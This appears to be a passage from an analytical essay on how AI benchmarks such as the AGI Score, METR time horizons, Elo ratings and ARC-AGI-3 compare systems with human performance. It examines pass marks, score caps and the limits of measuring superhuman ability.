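Whether people passed would also depend on the instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues write only that the AI "is presented with" the words. People who saw the list once would mostly fail after two days, but many could probably pass if they were allowed to rehearse it or use a memory technique. In everyday life, they would write the words down. A typical adult would probably do well on other tasks in the domain, such as remembering the plot of a story or what they discussed with someone last week, but lose a point on the word list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in this domain.

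### Solving competition problems

In algebra and in geometry, a system earns one point for SAT-level problems and a second for problems from the state and national rounds of MathCounts, an American competition for middle-school students. One algebra example uses a geometric sequence that begins with the whole numbers a, 720 and b, where a is less than 720 and b is greater. The task is to find the smallest possible b and add up its digits. The solver has to notice that a times b must equal 720 squared, then find the pair of factors closest to 720. They are 675 and 768, so the answer is 21. Many educated adults would have learned the necessary mathematics at school, but far fewer would solve the problem today.

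A system can earn full marks by solving more than 90% of the algebra problems and more than 95% of the geometry problems in MATH, a large collection of competition questions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), which introduced the collection, includes a small human trial. University students had an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two only because of small arithmetic errors.

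The medallist's 90% would not have exceeded either pass mark. But the comparison is loose, because the 20 problems came from every subject in MATH, and an expert with enough time could in principle solve them all. The trial is also far too small to show what well-educated adults would score. Still, the student who disliked mathematics got 40%, so an ordinary graduate who last studied algebra twenty years ago seems unlikely to get more than 90%.

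A literature graduate with solid school mathematics but no calculus might earn 5 of the 10 points for mathematics, with both points for arithmetic and one each for algebra, geometry and probability. GPT-5 received all 10.

### Whether the bar describes one person

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that they measure what well-educated people can frequently do, not the combined abilities of all such people. The second part of this reply is convincing, because the battery does not require a system to be a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a concert pianist at once, and one talented person could plausibly meet nearly all of its demands. Even if only one graduate in 10,000 would earn full marks, a country with ten million graduates would have a thousand such people.

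The first half depends on what share of adults "frequently" means. If 90% of well-educated adults met the bar in each domain, most of them could meet it in all ten. But the rules for speed exclude about half of them from each point, and the competition problems probably exclude many more. If the correlation between tasks were 0.5, only one well-educated adult in 16 would earn all 15 of the speed and fluency points that require average or typical performance, and full marks would also require the other 85 points.

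So someone could meet every requirement, but a typical person would not. An evaluator who sets each pass mark separately can easily miss this, because each requirement may look reasonable by itself. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to the stricter standard of doing anything that any human can do, but the objection also applies here to a lesser degree.

### Allowing weak domains, testing whole people or calling the bar an ideal

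An evaluator could let a system pass with a few weak domains. We can use the eleven random numbers to work out how many more people would pass under the same rule. The shared number is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest, so a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of domains from 0 to 10. If being above the median in eight domains were enough, 3 people in 11 would pass instead of 1 in 11.

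But the same rule would pass a system with no long-term memory at all, which is much worse than an ordinary human weakness. If scores in different domains correlate at 0.5, a typical person's weakest domain is at about the 14th percentile of their group. The rule would also need a minimum score for the weak domains.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that falls when a profile is uneven. The ordinary average treats a gain in one domain as full compensation for an equal loss in another. Fourati calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low scores, and then averages the results. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

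This measure separates ordinary unevenness from complete gaps quite well. A person who scores 100% in five domains and 60% in the other five averages 80%, as does a system that scores 100% in eight domains and zero in two. On Fourati's measure, the person would get about 77% and the system about 28%, although the system's result depends partly on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero. However, Fourati still defines AGI as 100% in all ten domains, so the measure doesn't make it any easier for people to qualify.

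A more direct solution would be to give the entire battery to a sample of well-educated adults and record each person's total score and lowest domain score. A system would match an ordinary well-educated adult if it reached the median for both. Somewhat fewer than half of the adults would pass, which is about right for such a claim. The disadvantage is that this requires running a trial.

Calling the bar an ideal requires no new data. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique of the 2025 definition, points out that the definition could mean either that some AGIs would score 100% or that all of them would. The critique rejects the second claim because an AI might reach human-like intelligence by combining parts or tools in ways the test forbids. Human results would probably refute that claim too. If people are generally intelligent and most of them would score below 100%, full marks can't be necessary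 for general intelligence, though they could still be good evidence of it.

The critique also warns that people might live with obvious AGIs for a hundred years while none of them met the definition. An ideal bar has this weakness, and also changes what lower scores mean. If well-educated adults averaged 80%, a system scoring 80% would match their average, but its AGI Score would suggest that it still had a fifth of the way to go. Until someone tests a sample of these adults, "ideal" is the more accurate label for 100%, and whole-person results would be the better basis for calling a system human-level.

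## Scoring systems that outperform people

The AGI Score gives at most 10 points for mathematics, and GPT-5 earned all of them in 2025, so the score cannot show any later improvement in that subject. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture, from the 1970s, states that if cutting a single link never splits a network in two, the network has a set of loops in which every link belongs to exactly two loops. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

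### For and against a cap

A cap is a ceiling set by the scoring rule, however hard the questions are. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues had set no cap, and a grader awarded 50 points for proving a famous conjecture. A system that otherwise had GPT-5's results would score 97%, even though it could remember nothing from one session to the next. The cap prevents excess in one domain from making up for a deficit in another. It also suits the score's purpose, which is only to show whether a system reaches the human bar.

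The main drawback is that readers can't see progress above the cap. Someone who compared the mathematics scores of a 2025 system and a 2026 system might conclude that AI had not improved. The cap also hides some of the abilities that matter most for safety. If a system became able to find new weaknesses in encryption, its developer would want to know, but the system's mathematics score would stay at 10.

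Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, but they provide no scale for it. An AGI Score of 100% could therefore describe a system that only just qualifies as AGI or one that is far beyond any human. An evaluator could keep the advantages of both capped and uncapped scores by capping the total and publishing an uncapped measure for each domain next to it. The uncapped measures would need a scale that continues above the human range.

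### Why percentiles run out

Suppose an evaluator tests a random sample of 2,000 adults and a system outscores them all. The evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 adult in 670 would beat the system, but can't tell from these results whether it is as good as the best person in 1,000 or better than everyone alive.

A sample of 2,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one person from the top 1 in 2,000 of the population, and about a 10% chance of including one from the top 1 in 20,000. The evaluator would have to test about 60,000 people to have a 95% chance of including someone from the top 1 in 20,000.

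Standard scores don't avoid this problem, even though an evaluator can calculate an IQ of 175. On a bell curve, the top 1 in 2,000 begins at an IQ of about 149. The sample contains hardly anyone above that, so the evaluator has to assume that the bell curve continues. The table compares the bell curve with the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails, using the same average and standard deviation for both.

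| Score on an IQ scale | People above it, bell curve | People above it, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 16% | 14% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 230 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 8,700 |

The curves nearly agree up to 130, but at 175 they differ by a factor of 400. A sample of 2,000 could help show which curve fits better up to about 145, but it would include too few people above that to show which fits better there. Claims about how rare an AI system's IQ of 175 would be among people therefore depend mostly on which curve the evaluator chose. Even if the bell curve were exactly right, the highest IQ among the world's 8.2 billion people would be about 195, so a higher score wouldn't match any person's rank.

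To find out whether a system outperforms everyone, an evaluator should recruit the best performers rather than a larger random sample. This is easy in chess, where the best players are well known, but much harder for reading comprehension or common sense, which have no world championships to identify the best performers.

### The top of a population scale

Romero and colleagues use levels rather than percentiles, which spreads out the rarest performances, but their scale also has an upper limit. If only one person in the world can do a task, the share who succeed is 1 in 8.2 billion, which corresponds to level 9.9 with a base of 10. If nobody can do it, the share is zero and the formula gives no finite level. At the start of 2026, this would have been true of both the Riemann hypothesis and any easier problem that nobody had solved.

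The top level also depends on the base. With the bases that Romero and colleagues fitted, it would be about 6.6 for volume and 14 for knowledge. In practice, the written descriptions put every demand from level 5 upwards into one category, so the scale can't distinguish between them. With a base of 10, that category would include both a task at exactly level 5, which about 82,000 people in the world could do, and a task that only one person could do.

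Romero and colleagues compare their project to James Watt's invention of horsepower, a unit that people can use for a mill or a light bulb. The comparison also suggests how a scale with human units could continue past the best human. Engineers can express a jet engine's power in horsepower, even though no horse could match it, because they measure work directly rather than ranking the engine among horses. An equivalent scale for cognition would need to measure something other than a system's rank among people.

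### Harder questions, stronger opponents and longer tasks

Item response models, such as the one behind the W scale, have no upper limit, but they need questions that the system sometimes gets wrong. A system whose ability is 40 W points above a question's difficulty has a 98.8% chance of answering it correctly, and one 60 points above has a 99.9% chance. On 40 questions of that difficulty, the weaker system would get a perfect score about 61% of the time and the stronger one about 95%. After a perfect score, the evaluator can say that a system's ability is probably above some level, but not how far above.

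In mathematics, evaluators are running short of questions hard enough to test the best models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a better model could hardly score higher. Unsolved problems are hard enough, but nobody knows how difficult one is until someone solves it, and publishing the solution spoils it as a test.

Human results can't show how hard a question is if no person can answer it. An evaluator could place one AI system on the scale using questions people can answer, use that system's results to estimate the difficulty of harder questions, and then test a stronger system on those. Each step adds error, and once people can't answer any of the questions, nobody can check whether the same ones are still hard for both people and AI systems.

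Head-to-head ratings replace questions with opponents. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the expected share of points for a player with rating A against an opponent with rating B is:

Expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91% of the available points, and a player with an 800-point lead 99%. No human chess player has reached 2,900, while the best programs are above 3,500 on computer rating lists. Such a program would win practically every game against a person, so those games would hardly show how large its lead is. Evaluators therefore get most of their information from games between programs. The resulting ratings rank the programs well, but the exact gap between people and the best programs depends on results from a chain of intermediate opponents.

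A chess game usually has a clear winner, but comparing two essays or two business plans requires a judge. Once both are better than anything the judge could write, the judge may prefer the more persuasive one even if the other is better. Ratings can therefore stay useful at higher levels of ability in fields where a less capable judge can still check the result, as a computer can check a formal proof.

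Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete. The evaluation organisation METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. Longer tasks are usually harder for the systems, so researchers can fit a curve and find the length at which a system succeeds half the time, called its **time horizon**. If a system completes 90% of the tasks that take experts one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 10% of those that take 64, its time horizon is eight hours. That is how long the experts take, and the system could be much faster. For a firm that needs 90% reliability, the relevant figure is one hour.

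Romero and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026. Going from one-hour tasks to a month of full-time work would take a little over four years.

The unit has a clear practical meaning, which an Elo rating or a W score lacks. But measuring long tasks is expensive. If three experts each attempt 20 month-long tasks, the evaluator has to pay for five years of work. Romero and colleagues also point out that the experts are a very specific group and, like any human sample, biased. A different group might need half the time or twice as long.

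Every task with a measured length is one that some expert finished, so a long time horizon doesn't show that a system can do things people can't. A system with a one-month horizon might be much faster or cheaper than the experts, but it would be succeeding at the kind of work they can also do. Before 2026, for example, nobody could have timed an expert proving the Riemann hypothesis, because no one had proved it.

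### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, and caps the result. It consists of 135 simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tested each game at a centre in San Francisco. None had seen the games before, and they received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

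Each move or click that affects the game counts as an action. For every level, the organisers rank the people who completed it by how few actions they needed. The human baseline is the third-best result if four or five people completed the level, and the sixth-best if ten did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores an AI system by dividing the baseline by the system's number of actions, squaring the result, and capping it at 115%. The table applies this to a level with a baseline of 20 actions.

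| Actions the system needs | Score without a cap | Actual level score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 111% | 111% |
| 10 | 400% | 115% |
| 2 | 10,000% | 115% |

(One equation in *ARC-AGI-3* places the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper whose researchers used the official scorer.)

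The organisers square the ratio because otherwise a system that needs twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which they consider too generous. They cap it so that one extreme result, such as using a loophole to finish a level in two actions, can't overwhelm the rest. The cap already applies when a system needs about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A system can score at most 100% on a game, and it gets no credit for levels it doesn't finish. If it completes only the first four of five levels, it can score at most 66.7%, however efficiently it played them.

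Within a finished game, a system can offset a small deficit on some levels with a small surplus on others. Suppose it scores 115% on each of the first four levels and 70% on the last. Its weighted average is exactly 100%, although it needed about 20% more actions than the baseline on the hardest level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers allowed this because, under the original cap of 100% per level, players who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still fell short of full marks. In April 2026 the organisers raised the cap and moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, since a single lucky run could set the old baseline.

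Under the new rules, a total of 100% means that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on average within each game, with limited credit for exceptional levels. The same page slightly overstates this by saying that the AI did so on every level.

### From 0.5% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Within eight months, a leading model had scored 100%. The table gives results for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model gets the same minimal interface as every other model and decides which notes to carry forward. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and can condense a long history, using features its developer built.

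| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the others. The set-up also affects which model scores highest. On the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of both versions of Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.7%, behind both versions of Astra, but its table doesn't label the set-ups.

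The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI's claims relied on the software around the model (the "harness"). Scores from the two set-ups differ by 37 percentage points, so nobody should quote 99.9% without naming the set-up. But the adapted set-up doesn't tell the model how to play. It lets the model keep its reasoning, which arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because people remember why they made their last move. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

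The test set-up can also make a model appear to lack an ability it has. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but it did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI's researchers were puzzled. On the standard leaderboard at the time, no leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82, which 8 of 11 members of the public finished. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history, Sol completed all six levels.

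### What 100% says about outperforming people

The baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete a level, so full marks require better than typical performance. In the public games, which are easier than the ones used for official scores, people finished every level in only 145 of 342 attempts. Most people who tried these games would therefore have scored below 100%.

However, a system can get full marks without outperforming the best people. The baseline is the median among testers who complete a level, so if five of ten complete it, the third-best sets the baseline and two people may have needed fewer actions. A forum commenter, momom2, rightly complains that the scoring rule prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. The commenter also says the rule amounts in practice to a test of whether a system matches the best human, but the baseline is a median, and the score is not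 as close to pass or fail as this suggests. A system that needs 40% more actions than the baseline still gets about half marks for the level.

The action counts are the evidence that GPT-6 Astra outperformed most of the testers. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, in the adapted set-up, it beat the baseline on 96% of levels, needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, and scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a run at a lower setting. A system that needed exactly 51.7% fewer actions on every level would have an uncapped score of about 429%, and a later system that needed 80% fewer would have one of 2,500%, but both would officially score 100%.

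The difference between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore shows almost nothing about how much the newer model improved. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, to compare runs with the same score. For another set of games, AI GameStore, it sets the median person's score at 100, so a system with three times the median person's points would get 300. This scale shows how far a system exceeds the median person, but tripling that person's points may take much less skill in one game than in another.

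Removing the cap on ARC-AGI-3 scores would help only up to a point, because no one can finish a level in fewer actions than its shortest solution. If the baseline is 50 actions and the shortest solution takes 20, the highest uncapped score is 625%. Even a perfect player would rarely reach it on a first attempt, because they would have to use some actions to learn how the game works. The organisers already estimate the shortest solution and record the fewest actions any tester needed on each level. They could publish a system's results next to both figures to show whether it beat the best tester and how much it could still improve.

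Action counts also leave out thinking time and money. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 to produce, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used fewer actions than people but cost about 27 times as much per game.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep using actions less efficiently than people, exploring far more even when they eventually won. But it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. It plans to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether systems can come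 up with original ideas.
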